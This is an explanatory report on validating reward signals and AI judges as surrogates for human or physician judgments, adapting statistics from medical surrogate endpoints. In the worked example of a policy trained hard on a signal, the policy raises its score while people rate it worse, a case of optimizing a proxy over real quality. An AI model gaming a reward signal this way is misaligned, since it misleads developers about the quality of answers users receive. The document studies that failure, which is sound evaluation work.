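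People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who ignored it. But in the control group, people who followed suggestions about hobbies also reported greater well-being than those who didn't. Without that group, a developer could have credited the personal advice with the difference. The trial covered a single conversation and relied on self-reports, so it does not rule out a benefit from longer use or for people with more serious problems.

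Some early gains do last. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group. The chatbot's advantage was still detectable, though smaller than after seven days. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial with students at several institutions, found small improvements in loneliness and belonging over time.

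Measuring outcomes later takes more time and loses more participants. Luettgau and colleagues retained about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks, while the Character.AI survey retained 37% over a year. A practical compromise is to use an early judgment for routine work and follow a smaller random sample of users for longer, to check that the early judgment still predicts their later outcomes.

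### Which prompts and which summary

Prompts written by researchers can make a policy look better than it will be in use. MIT Sloan reports that language models gave better financial advice when the prompt spelled out assumptions about life expectancy, retirement age and taxes. A typical user just asks where to invest $50 plus $25 a month. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) collected health questions from students, faculty and staff, and compared the answers by medical specialty, prompt length and whether the person posed as a patient or a professional. Reference prompts should come from the product's own users, in their own words. Questions where a mistake could be dangerous need a separate sample, since a random one may contain very few.

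The choice of summary can change which policy looks better. Suppose a new policy raises the ratings of 95 out of 100 answers by 0.2 points on a five-point scale but lowers the other five by 3 points each, because they now contain dangerous errors. The new policy wins 95% of the comparisons, and its mean rating is 0.04 points higher (95 × 0.2 − 5 × 3 = 4 points over 100 answers), so both measures favor it. The rate of serious failures favors the old policy, because the new one gives five more dangerous answers per 100.

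The ranking of real systems can also change with the outcome measured. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) had physicians examine 888 answers by four chatbots to 222 patient questions. Llama had the highest share of problematic answers, at 43.2%, but tied with GPT-4o on unsafe answers, at 13%. Claude had the lowest share of both, with 21.6% problematic and 5% unsafe. These models are now old, but the study still shows how imprecise a failure rate is in a sample of this size. Claude's 5% is about 11 of 222 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 9%.

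How common an outcome appears also depends on whether it is counted per message or per person. In the advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of the model's messages. Because each conversation contained many messages, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one such message if a filter had not removed those messages. An average over people can also hide a group that fares badly. Over the month of daily conversations, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

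### When the person's opinion is the outcome

For some requests, only the opinion of the person asking counts. If a user wants a lighter tone in a wedding toast and prefers the second draft, no expert can show that the first was better. The user's approval is then the outcome to predict, and a developer who overrules it is only replacing the user's taste with someone else's.

Some evidence suggests that tone can be separated from substance. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found no significant difference in how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Participants changed their minds because of what the reply endorsed, not how friendly it was. But they read only one reply, whereas Kirk and colleagues studied people over a month and found that relationship-seeking models moved them about 14 points, on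 a 100-point scale, toward seeing the AI as a friend and not a tool. Besides using a warm tone, those models simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experience.

Many requests involve both taste and fact. A user can judge the tone of a medical answer while a physician judges its content, provided the developer keeps the two ratings separate. For a product people use every day, asking about tone again after a few weeks is worthwhile, because a tone users liked at first may have lost its appeal.

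### Reference labels from another model

Physicians are expensive, so many AI studies take their reference labels from a stronger model. Even careful studies of people do this for some labels. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each shortened passage still contained the answer, and Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models for relationship-seeking. A developer who tests a reward signal against such labels is checking one surrogate against another.

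Good agreement at each step does not guarantee good agreement overall. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.7 with the stronger model's labels, and those labels have a correlation of 0.7 with physicians' verdicts. The correlation between the signal and the physicians can then lie anywhere within

0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51,

that is, from −0.02 to 1. It is 0.49 if the signal and the physicians have nothing in common beyond what the stronger model's labels capture. If the signal and the stronger model share a liking for confident prose that physicians lack, it will be lower.

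A study that uses labels generated by a model can show that a cheap signal reproduces an expensive model's verdicts and could replace that model. It can also test whether a statistical method works as intended. It cannot show that people would agree with the labels or benefit from the answers.

Such labels are more useful if people have checked the model on the same task. For their advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors grade sample answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 4, then trained a small model on the grades. It gave the right level 70% of the time. A second version separated levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4 with 96% accuracy, compared with 93% for GPT-4o without special training. But these groups leave out level 2, where mistakes are probably most likely. The 0.09% figure for harmful messages comes from a manual review of the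 messages the automated grader flagged, so it leaves out any harmful advice the grader missed.

Such a check can go out of date. University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this happens with search systems. Researchers first confirm that an AI judge agrees with people about current systems. Developers then build the judge's signals into their next systems, which improves the results by human standards too. After that, the judge increasingly favors systems that share its signals over systems that serve people better. In the article's extreme example, the relevant documents are defined as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, so BM25 gets a perfect score. The article argues that this problem occurs but does not measure how fast a judge goes out of date. Its proposed remedy of collecting new human judgments in every cycle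 is sensible.

People need to supply the labels when the task is new, when a policy has trained on the reference model's scores or outputs, or before a release that could seriously harm someone. Human labels are also noisy, and a second independent reference can help measure that noise. If the true outcome is something that happens to the user, such as recovering from an illness, a grade from a model or a physician is only a surrogate for it.

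### Example: a medical question-answering assistant

One example is an assistant that answers health questions from the public. Patients' health matters most, but serious harm is rare and may take weeks to appear. The specification therefore uses physicians' verdicts as the working outcome and includes a later check on whether those verdicts predict what happens to users. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

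| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace the current policy with a new one |
| Main prompts | 1,000 health questions drawn at random from recent conversations, with users' consent, in their own words and with the earlier turns; both policies answer every question |
| High-risk prompts | 300 more questions about emergencies, children, pregnancy and drug doses, with separate results |
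| Raters | Two physicians per answer, working independently; a third decides if they disagree about safety |
| Hidden from raters | Which policy wrote the answer, and all automatic scores |
| Time and help | Ten minutes per answer, with clinical guidelines and a drug database but no AI assistant |
| Main outcome | Could a patient who acted on this answer come to serious harm? Yes or no |
| Second outcome | How correct and complete is the answer, from 1 to 5? |
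| Refusals and unfinished answers | Physicians rate them like any other answer |
| Summary | Change in the share of unsafe answers, and change in the mean quality rating |
| Standard for release | The 95% confidence intervals rule out a rise of 2 percentage points in unsafe answers and a fall of 0.1 points in mean quality |
| Users' ratings | Used as the outcome for tone only |
| Later check | 2,000 consenting users, randomly assigned to the two policies, report after four weeks whether the problem improved and whether they delayed care they needed; people who stopped using the assistant still count |

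Suppose physicians find that on 3% of the main prompts only the old policy's answer is unsafe, and on another 3% only the new policy's is. The measured difference is zero, and its confidence interval extends about 1.5 points in each direction, so the new policy meets the safety standard's 2-point limit. That limit is loose for a medical product, since a policy could pass while giving almost 20 more unsafe answers per 1,000 than the old one. Halving the width of the interval would take 4,000 prompts. Even with 1,000 prompts, two physicians who each spend ten minutes per answer would need about 670 hours in total to review the 2,000 answers. Few developers could pay for that much physician time at every checkpoint, so they need cheaper signals that predict the physicians' verdicts.

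## Testing agreement on individual responses

A developer looking for cheaper signals can start with answers that physicians have already rated. Suppose two policies answer the same medical questions, physicians rate every answer from 1 to 5, and several reward signals also score every answer. The developer can then use this dataset to test whether the signals account for the difference between the policies, and whether they identify the better of two answers to the same question.

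### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed four criteria for a surrogate:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome.

The fourth criterion does most of the work. If Y is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, it requires

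P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

Statisticians call this conditional independence of Y and Z given S. The made-up drug trial described earlier violates this condition, because patients with a normal marker died at a higher rate on the drug than on placebo.

For language models, Z is the policy that wrote the response. If an answer from the old policy and one from the new policy have the same score on every signal, physicians should on average rate them equally. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) also hold the prompt fixed when they state this condition. This matters because a weak policy may score 80 out of 100 only on easy questions, while a strong one also scores 80 on hard questions. Medicine has a similar problem that is harder to fix. In *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models*, Roberts, Elliott and Taylor (2022) object that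 the criteria compare patients by a marker value observed after treatment, so they show correlation, not causation. Patients who reach a normal marker value without the drug may already have been healthier before treatment.

A signal can meet the fourth criterion even when its average is misleading. Suppose physicians give a 4 to every answer that scores 60 or more and a 3 to those that score 40. The old policy scores 60 on every answer, while the new one scores 90 on half of its answers and 40 on the rest. The mean score rises from 60 to 65 but the mean rating falls from 4 to 3.5, even though the score completely determines the rating. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) points out that, in general, Prentice's criterion does not rule out the surrogate paradox.

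### Testing a whole bundle

With several signals, the developer can fit a regression that predicts the rating from all of them and from the policy:

rating = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + … + bₖSₖ + cP + error

Here P is 0 for the old policy and 1 for the new one. The coefficient c is the remaining policy effect, the difference in average rating between old and new answers with the same scores. Since both policies answered the same prompts, the developer can also subtract the old answer's values from the new answer's, prompt by prompt, and fit

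change in rating = c + b₁ × (change in S₁) + … + bₖ × (change in Sₖ) + error.

This version removes anything about a prompt that raises or lowers both ratings equally.

If c is negative, the new policy's answers are worse than their scores predict, for example because they include invented doses that no signal checks. If c is positive, physicians value something that the signals don't measure. But c can also differ from zero when the signals are unbiased.

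Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 among each policy's answers and the new policy is 0.2 points better. A judge's score equals true quality plus a random error, also with a variance of 1. The mean score then rises by the correct amount, 0.2. But half of the variation in scores is error, so the regression gives the score a coefficient of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The score accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points of the gain, and the other 0.1 appears as a policy effect. Averaging four such judges with independent errors would raise the coefficient to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and shrink the policy effect to 0.04.

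Random error of this kind leaves a remainder with the same sign as the total gain. A clear remainder with the opposite sign therefore suggests a bias that differs between the policies, or a regression with the wrong shape. In the example with scores of 40, 60 and 90, a straight-line regression would give a policy effect of −0.6 where none exists. Plotting ratings against scores for each policy would reveal the problem.

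A bundle can also pass when it should not. If the new policy always uses bullet points and the old one never does, a signal for layout identifies the policy. The regression then cannot separate the effect of layout from the effect of everything else that changed, and it may attribute the whole gain to layout. The next policy could use bullet points without being any better. The more signals a bundle contains, the more likely it is that some combination of them identifies the policy. Before trusting a small c, a developer should check how well the signals alone predict which policy wrote an answer.

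The same kind of regression shows whether one more signal is worth adding. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* applies it to 1,255 attempts by AI agents to write a test for a known software bug. An attempt succeeded if its test failed on the buggy code, passed with the developers' real fix and still failed after an unrelated change. Neither the agents nor the judges saw the fix. The baseline prediction used two things a developer would already know, the result of running the test on the buggy code and the cost of the attempt. The researchers then added an AI judge's score for how well the agent had worked.

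They measured how much each judge improved AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing. By themselves, all five judges looked informative, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Once the baseline was in the regression, each of the four smaller judges added at most 0.023, with a confidence interval that included zero. The largest added 0.050 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.095). This gain shrank to 0.020, with an interval that just included zero, after the researchers added eight simple features of each attempt, such as how many files the agent had read. A signal that correlates well with the outcome may therefore contribute little to a combination that already contains similar information.

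### The proportion of the effect explained

A yes-or-no test is awkward, since few surrogates capture an effect completely. In 1992, Laurence Freedman, Barry Graubard and Arthur Schatzkin proposed a proportion instead. A developer fits the regression once without the signals, which gives the total policy effect d, and once with them, which gives the remaining effect c. The proportion explained is

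PE = 1 − c/d.

If the new policy raises the mean rating by 0.20, and 0.05 of that remains after accounting for the signals, the proportion is 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 75%.

The name is misleading because the result can fall below 0 or above 1. If the remaining effect is −0.10, the proportion is 150%. In the made-up drug trial, the drug raises the death rate by 2 percentage points overall and by 8 points among patients with the same marker value, so the marker "explains" 1 − 8/2 = −300% of the effect. The two coefficients are much easier to interpret than their ratio. They show that the drug does large harm and that the improvement in the marker hides most of it.

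The ratio is also very imprecise when the total effect is small compared with its standard error. Suppose the 75% comes from about 300 rated answers per policy, with standard errors of 0.08 for the total effect and 0.06 for the remaining effect. The total effect is clearly above zero, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.36. But if the two errors are correlated as they normally are in such regressions, Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives a range of about 36% to 214% for the proportion. With about 5,000 answers per policy, the range would narrow to 64% to 88%.

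Sample size is a problem in medicine too. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, write that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to validate the fourth criterion. A small study will often find no significant remaining effect just because it is small. With the standard error of 0.06 above, a conventional test would miss a true remaining effect of −0.10 about 62% of the time. A developer who takes "not significant" to mean that the signals capture everything is therefore more likely to reach that conclusion by collecting less data.

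A better approach is to decide beforehand how large a remaining effect would be harmless, then require the whole confidence interval to lie within that limit. For a limit of 0.05 points in either direction, the example would need at least 1,700 rated answers per policy, even if the estimate were exactly zero.

### Agreement between prompts and within a prompt

The simplest and most common check is the correlation between a signal and human ratings over all responses. This correlation can be high even if the signal never identifies the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is easy to adapt to reward signals. Suppose a change of policy raises the score by 1 and lowers the rating by 1. Half of the prompts are easy, which adds 10 to both, and each measurement has a random error with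 a variance of 1. The correlation is (10² − 1)/(10² + 5) = 0.94 over all responses, but −0.2 among prompts of equal difficulty. The score separates easy prompts from hard ones very well, but it is higher for the worse policy.

To separate the two kinds of agreement, one can split every score into the mean for its prompt and the response's deviation from that mean, then do the same for the ratings. The overall correlation is a weighted sum:

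r = √(B_S × B_Y) × r_between + √(W_S × W_Y) × r_within

B_S is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and W_S is the share within prompts. B_Y and W_Y are the corresponding shares for ratings. The between-prompt correlation is calculated from the prompt means, and the within-prompt correlation is calculated from the deviations from those means. Best-of-n selection depends only on the deviations.

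Landesberg measured both on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses from versions of Llama, Meta's open model, and a judge scored every response from 0 to 100. The overall correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Since 74% of the variance in scores and 81% of the variance in labels lay between prompts, the formula gives roughly

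0.47 = 0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.41 + 0.06.

A judge that could not rank responses to the same prompt would still have reached 0.41, so agreement within prompts contributed only 0.06 of the 0.47.

### What selection gains

A correlation does not directly show how much better the chosen responses are. Landesberg therefore also reports recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves:

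recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

In the earlier example of four candidates with quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the possible gain over a random pick is 0.90 − 0.7425 = 0.1575. A judge that gives all four the same score recovers none of it. One that ties the first two and rejects the others gets 0.80 on average, a recovery of 0.0575/0.1575 = 37%. One that always picks the second candidate gets 0.70, which is worse than chance, so its recovery is −27%.

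Suppose a second, harder prompt has four candidates, each 0.50 worse than its counterpart on the first. A judge that gives 80 to every answer on the first prompt and 40 to every answer on the second has an overall correlation with quality of 0.94, but its recovery is zero.

In the 5,000-prompt study, the judge recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best response 31.6% of the time. It used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Easy comparisons could have hidden this weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to the four for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart.

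He also tested five judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer judges may do better. Landesberg suggests that selection becomes useful at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The table is consistent with that threshold, but the threshold is rough. His conversion table implies that a correlation of 0.17 should recover 25%, but the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered 21%.

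The reference labels in the main study probably do not come from people. Landesberg takes stored scores "as given" and does not name their source, but the prompts and policies closely match the benchmark in Landesberg and Narayan's earlier study, where GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. If the labels are the same, the study measures agreement with GPT-5, and GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect its relation to that model. The March study also lists GPT-5 as its main judge, so the judge and the reference would be the same model. The formula for splitting the correlation holds whoever supplied the labels, but the 21% does not show how well the judge would match human judgments.

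Math problems avoid this difficulty because their answers are either right or wrong. In a test with 512 problems and 32 responses to each, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%. The gap between the two correlations was smaller, as expected, because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems.

In most of these tests, the responses came from different policies. A product is more likely to draw several responses from one policy, and those responses may be harder to tell apart. In a pilot that used responses from a single policy, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2's labels, so the exact figures are unreliable.

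### Comparing responses directly

If ties are the problem, having the judge choose between two responses may help. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs. Scoring each response separately left 59.8% of the pairs tied and recovered 21.1% of the possible gain. Having the judge pick the better response reduced ties to 3.9% and raised recovery to 61.2%. Among the pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference preferred one response, the judge's direct choices matched the reference 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its scores did not record.

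The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, which raises both recovery figures. More importantly, direct comparison lost its advantage when Landesberg compared every pair among four candidates and chose the overall winner. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it recovered 12.3%, compared with 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5, it recovered 68.6%, compared with 79.8%. These trials used only 100 and 40 prompts. Direct comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. The 79.8% is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% in the main study if GPT-5 was the judge in both.

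Other ways of breaking ties improved accuracy only slightly. Averaging five scores per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% in a 500-prompt sample, but the share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Converting scores to the scale of the reference labels cannot change which response ranks highest unless the conversion also uses other information, such as response length. A developer should therefore test the selection method on the same number of candidates that the product will use.

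### Agreement beyond chance

When the judgment is a category, such as safe or unsafe, developers often report the percentage of cases in which a judge agrees with people. If physicians call 5% of answers unsafe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with them 95% of the time and catches no unsafe answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the physicians each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, and 0 for the judge that labels every response "safe", because its p_o and p_e are both 0.95.

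*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of chatbot answers, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the whole gap to chance, but chance explains only part of it. If chance agreement is about one third, as the paper estimates, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, since the percentages leave out pairs that people called equal and kappa apparently includes them. A judge that rarely declares a tie would therefore score much better on percentage agreement than on kappa.

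Kappa also depends on the order in which researchers present the responses. In the usual setup of another benchmark, RewardBench, the response that people preferred always comes first. The human labels therefore never vary, so every judge gets a kappa of 0, however often it agrees with them. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

The order of the responses also affects judges' verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.979 out of 1. But swapping the two responses changed its verdict on 37% of pairs. Repeating the test reveals random error but not position bias, because a judge that always favors one position makes the same error every time. A judge that does well on one task may also do poorly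 on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences in conversation therefore needs a separate test before it is used to check facts or code.

### Choosing responses and training on the signals

High within-prompt agreement and good recovery show that a bundle is useful for choosing among responses from the tested policies on similar prompts. They do not show that training on the bundle would help, because training produces new kinds of response. Landesberg did not measure training, but he reasons that a signal which ranks responses poorly would make learning slow or noisy, because training also depends on differences between responses to the same prompt.

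Passing Prentice's test is also inconclusive. Schultzberg proves that the fourth criterion can hold in every policy comparison even when gains on the surrogate don't predict changes in human ratings across comparisons. For example, one policy change might add 50 words to answers for users who want detail and raise their ratings by 0.2, while another adds 50 words for users who want brevity and lowers their ratings by 0.2. Length may account for the whole change in ratings within each comparison, but a developer who knows only that the next policy adds 50 words cannot tell whether ratings will rise or fall.

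Conversely, he proves that a signal can fail the criterion in every comparison and still predict the gain perfectly. For example, the judge with purely random errors always leaves a remaining policy effect, yet over enough prompts its mean score rises by exactly as much as the mean rating. To find out whether a bundle behaves like the word count or like this judge, a developer has to compare gains in scores with gains in ratings across many policy changes.

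## Testing agreement across policies

Cancer researchers faced the same task with drug trials. In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and three colleagues published a method that treats each randomized trial as one data point. Buyse and colleagues call this method an accepted approach when researchers have individual patient records from several trials.

### One data point per comparison

The method has two stages. For language models, the first stage fits two regressions to the responses in each comparison i:

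score = mᵢ + αᵢP + error

rating = nᵢ + βᵢP + error

P is again 0 for the old policy and 1 for the new one, so αᵢ is the gain in the score and βᵢ is the gain in the human rating. The correlation between the two errors measures individual-level agreement after accounting for differences between policies and between comparisons.

The second stage relates the two sets of gains:

βᵢ = γ₀ + γ₁αᵢ + uᵢ

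The slope γ₁ converts score points into rating points, and uᵢ is the part of the human gain that the score does not predict. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in human gains that the score gains account for:

R² = 1 − Var(u) / Var(β)

If the intercept γ₀ is well above zero, people prefer the new policies even when the score has not changed, so the score is missing something they value.

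A developer can only estimate the two gains from a limited number of prompts and votes. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* describes a common shortcut of estimating both treatment effects in each trial and then fitting an ordinary regression, usually giving some trials more weight. This treats the estimated effect on the surrogate as exact. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints*, compared the shortcut with models that include error in both effects. The average predictions were about equally good, but leaving out some of the uncertainty can make them look more certain than they are.

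The fuller models also allow the two errors to be correlated. This matters for language models because the scores and ratings often come from the same prompts. If a sample of prompts happens to suit the new policy, both gains rise, so even equally good policies would show some agreement. A developer can measure this correlation by resampling the prompts many times and recalculating both gains each time. A simpler solution is to compute the scores on one set of prompts and collect the ratings on another.

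Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect in 2006 to determine how large a gain in the score is enough, which R² does not show. It is the smallest gain on the surrogate from which one can predict, with 95% confidence, that the true outcome will improve at all.

### Example: six policy comparisons

In this made-up example, the human gain is the percentage of votes for the new policy minus 50, so a gain of 4 means people preferred the new policy 54% of the time. The last column shows the prediction from a line fitted to the other five comparisons.

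| Comparison | Gain in signal | Human win-rate gain (points) | Prediction from the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| E | 0.5 | 5 | 8.2 |
| F | 0.6 | 10 | 7.3 |

An ordinary regression on all six gives

win-rate gain = −0.2 + 14.9 × signal gain,

with an R² of 0.77. Each extra 0.1 on the signal therefore goes with about 1.5 more points of win rate. The intercept is close to zero, as it should be. But six comparisons leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 26 for the slope, and from roughly 0.06 to 0.97 for R². The predictions in the last column have an R² of only about 0.5 with the actual gains, which is a fairer guide to how well the line would do on a new policy.

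For a new policy with a signal gain of x, the 95% prediction limits are

−0.2 + 14.9x ± 2.78 × 1.69 × √(1 + 1/6 + (x − 0.35)²/0.175).

Here 1.69 is the typical distance of the points from the line, in percentage points, and 2.78 is the multiplier for six data points and two fitted numbers. At a signal gain of 0.2, the line predicts 2.8 points, but the 95% limits run from −2.6 to 8.1. The lower limit reaches zero at a signal gain of about 0.35, which is the surrogate threshold effect. A developer who wants both limits above zero would need a larger gain, even though the three policies with smaller gains all did better with people.

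The developer then adds a seventh policy, trained much harder on the signal. Its signal gain is 1.2, twice the previous maximum, but its win rate falls by 6 points. The original line predicted a rise of 17.6 points, with limits from about 7 to 28. Including this policy in the regression changes the slope from 14.9 to −6.8 and lowers R² to 0.24.

Neither line summarizes all seven results well. The signal seems to work for moderate gains and to fail somewhere between 0.6 and 1.2, but one point is not enough to locate where. The developer should keep the seventh result, plot it, and trust the original line only for gains up to 0.6 from similar training. R² should be reported with the slope, because on its own a value of 0.24 would be misleading and could equally come from a weak positive relationship.

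### Pathological complete response

Pathological complete response, the breast cancer marker from the start of the report, shows how much the two levels can differ. *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer* (Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the 12 trials behind that example. Patients with no invasive cancer left in the breast or lymph nodes died at 0.36 times the rate of other patients (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.42). Among patients with one aggressive subtype who were treated with the drug trastuzumab, the ratio was 0.08.

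For the trial-level analysis, Cortazar and colleagues could use only the 9,440 patients in suitable randomized comparisons. They compared each treatment's effect on complete response with its effect on later outcomes, correcting for estimation error. R² was 0.03 (interval 0 to 0.25) for survival without relapse or other serious events and 0.24 (interval 0 to 0.70) for overall survival. Because the second interval was so wide, they could not rule out that complete response is a moderately good surrogate for overall survival.

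Arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose 90% of patients with a complete response are relapse-free after five years, compared with 75% of the others. A drug that raises the complete response rate from 20% to 30% would then raise the relapse-free share by 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 percentage points, even if complete response caused the whole difference. A small side effect, or chance, could easily hide that increase. Policy comparisons have the same problem when a signal differs only slightly between policies and people's preferences depend on many other things.

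Critics of the pooled analysis pointed out that it included few trials, with a narrow range of effects. Conforti, Pala and colleagues (2021) responded in *Evaluation of pathological complete response as surrogate endpoint* by analyzing 54 trials with 32,611 patients and 67 comparisons, including newer drugs. The relative chance of a complete response ranged from 0.52 to 3.0, yet R² was only 0.14 for disease-free survival (0.00 to 0.29) and 0.08 for overall survival (0.00 to 0.22). Based on the fitted slope, doubling the complete response rate was associated with a hazard of relapse or death about 17% lower.

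Conforti and colleagues calculated the surrogate threshold effect for disease-free survival. A drug would have to multiply the complete response rate by 5.19 before one could confidently predict any benefit, and no comparison in the collection came near that. They could not estimate a threshold for overall survival.

An earlier meta-analysis of HER2-positive breast cancer, the kind that trastuzumab targets, was more encouraging, with a trial-level R² of 0.63 for event-free survival and 0.29 for overall survival, according to The ASCO Post. But Conforti and colleagues report a similarly weak association in every subgroup they examined, including HER2-positive disease. The FDA still accepts the marker, but only for accelerated approval. This is defensible because the marker strongly predicts which patients will do well, as long as nobody takes it as proof that a drug works.

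Disease-free survival was a much better surrogate in trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, where Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level R² of 0.85, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00. However, this analysis left out one outlying trial. A developer who dropped the seventh policy from the example above would get a similarly reassuring result but lose the only warning about heavy training.

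### How high R² should be

Agencies that decide whether health systems should pay for a drug have had to set standards for this. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports that IQWiG, the German assessment institute, and EUnetHTA, a European network of such bodies, describe a correlation of at least 0.85 as high, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.72. Conforti and colleagues used guidelines that call an R² of 0.7 or more strong, 0.5 to 0.69 moderate and anything lower weak.

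There is no international agreement on a minimum correlation. Simon and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and note that some statisticians would accept any correlation above 0.5 (an R² above 0.25). In Germany, a surrogate that has not passed validation can still count as proof of added benefit if a drug's effect on it is large enough under the surrogate threshold approach. Otherwise, the company can present the result, but the authorities do not accept it as proof.

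The six-policy example passes both the 0.7 and the 0.72 cut-off, although its interval begins near zero. A rule that looks only at the estimate would therefore accept signals on very thin evidence. R² also depends on which policies the developer happened to compare. Keep the same slope, the same scatter and the same average gain, and change only how widely the signal gains are spread:

| Spread of signal gains | R² | Surrogate threshold effect |
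|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| As in the example | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Twice as wide | 0.93 | 0.35 |

The signal is equally accurate in every row, but under the guidelines it would count as weak in the first row and strong in the other two. The threshold effect depends on the slope and the scatter, so it stays the same across the rows, at least while it lies near the middle of the data. It is in the signal's own units, so a developer can compare it directly with the gain of a new policy.

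Even a narrow interval accounts only for sampling error. In the older colorectal cancer trials described earlier, the interval for R² was 0.88 to 1.00, but the later analysis gave 0.24 to 0.68. The first interval did not account for better treatments after progression because none of those older trials had them.

The best-supported surrogate in these sources is how fast the kidneys lose filtering capacity. Taylor and colleagues analyzed individual records from a collection of 66 trials and report a trial-level R² of 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00). Slowing the loss by 0.75 units a year was associated with a 23% lower hazard of kidney failure or a similarly serious decline, and the intercept was close to zero. This surrogate has an unusual advantage because patients cannot reach kidney failure without losing filtering capacity. A judge's impression of an explanation has no such connection to whether the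 explanation is correct. The closest reward signal would be a thorough set of tests for code whose only purpose is to pass those tests.

### Evidence from training language models

Research on reward models has mostly examined whether a reward model's accuracy on a test set predicts how good a language model becomes after training with that reward model. Each data point in these studies pairs a different reward model with the policy it produced, whereas the method above follows one signal across many policies. The results are still useful because they show whether tests on individual responses, which take less work, could replace tests on trained policies.

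Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They built ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as a substitute for human judgment in evaluating the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results in best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The experiment involved no human raters, and later studies have used more realistic reward models.

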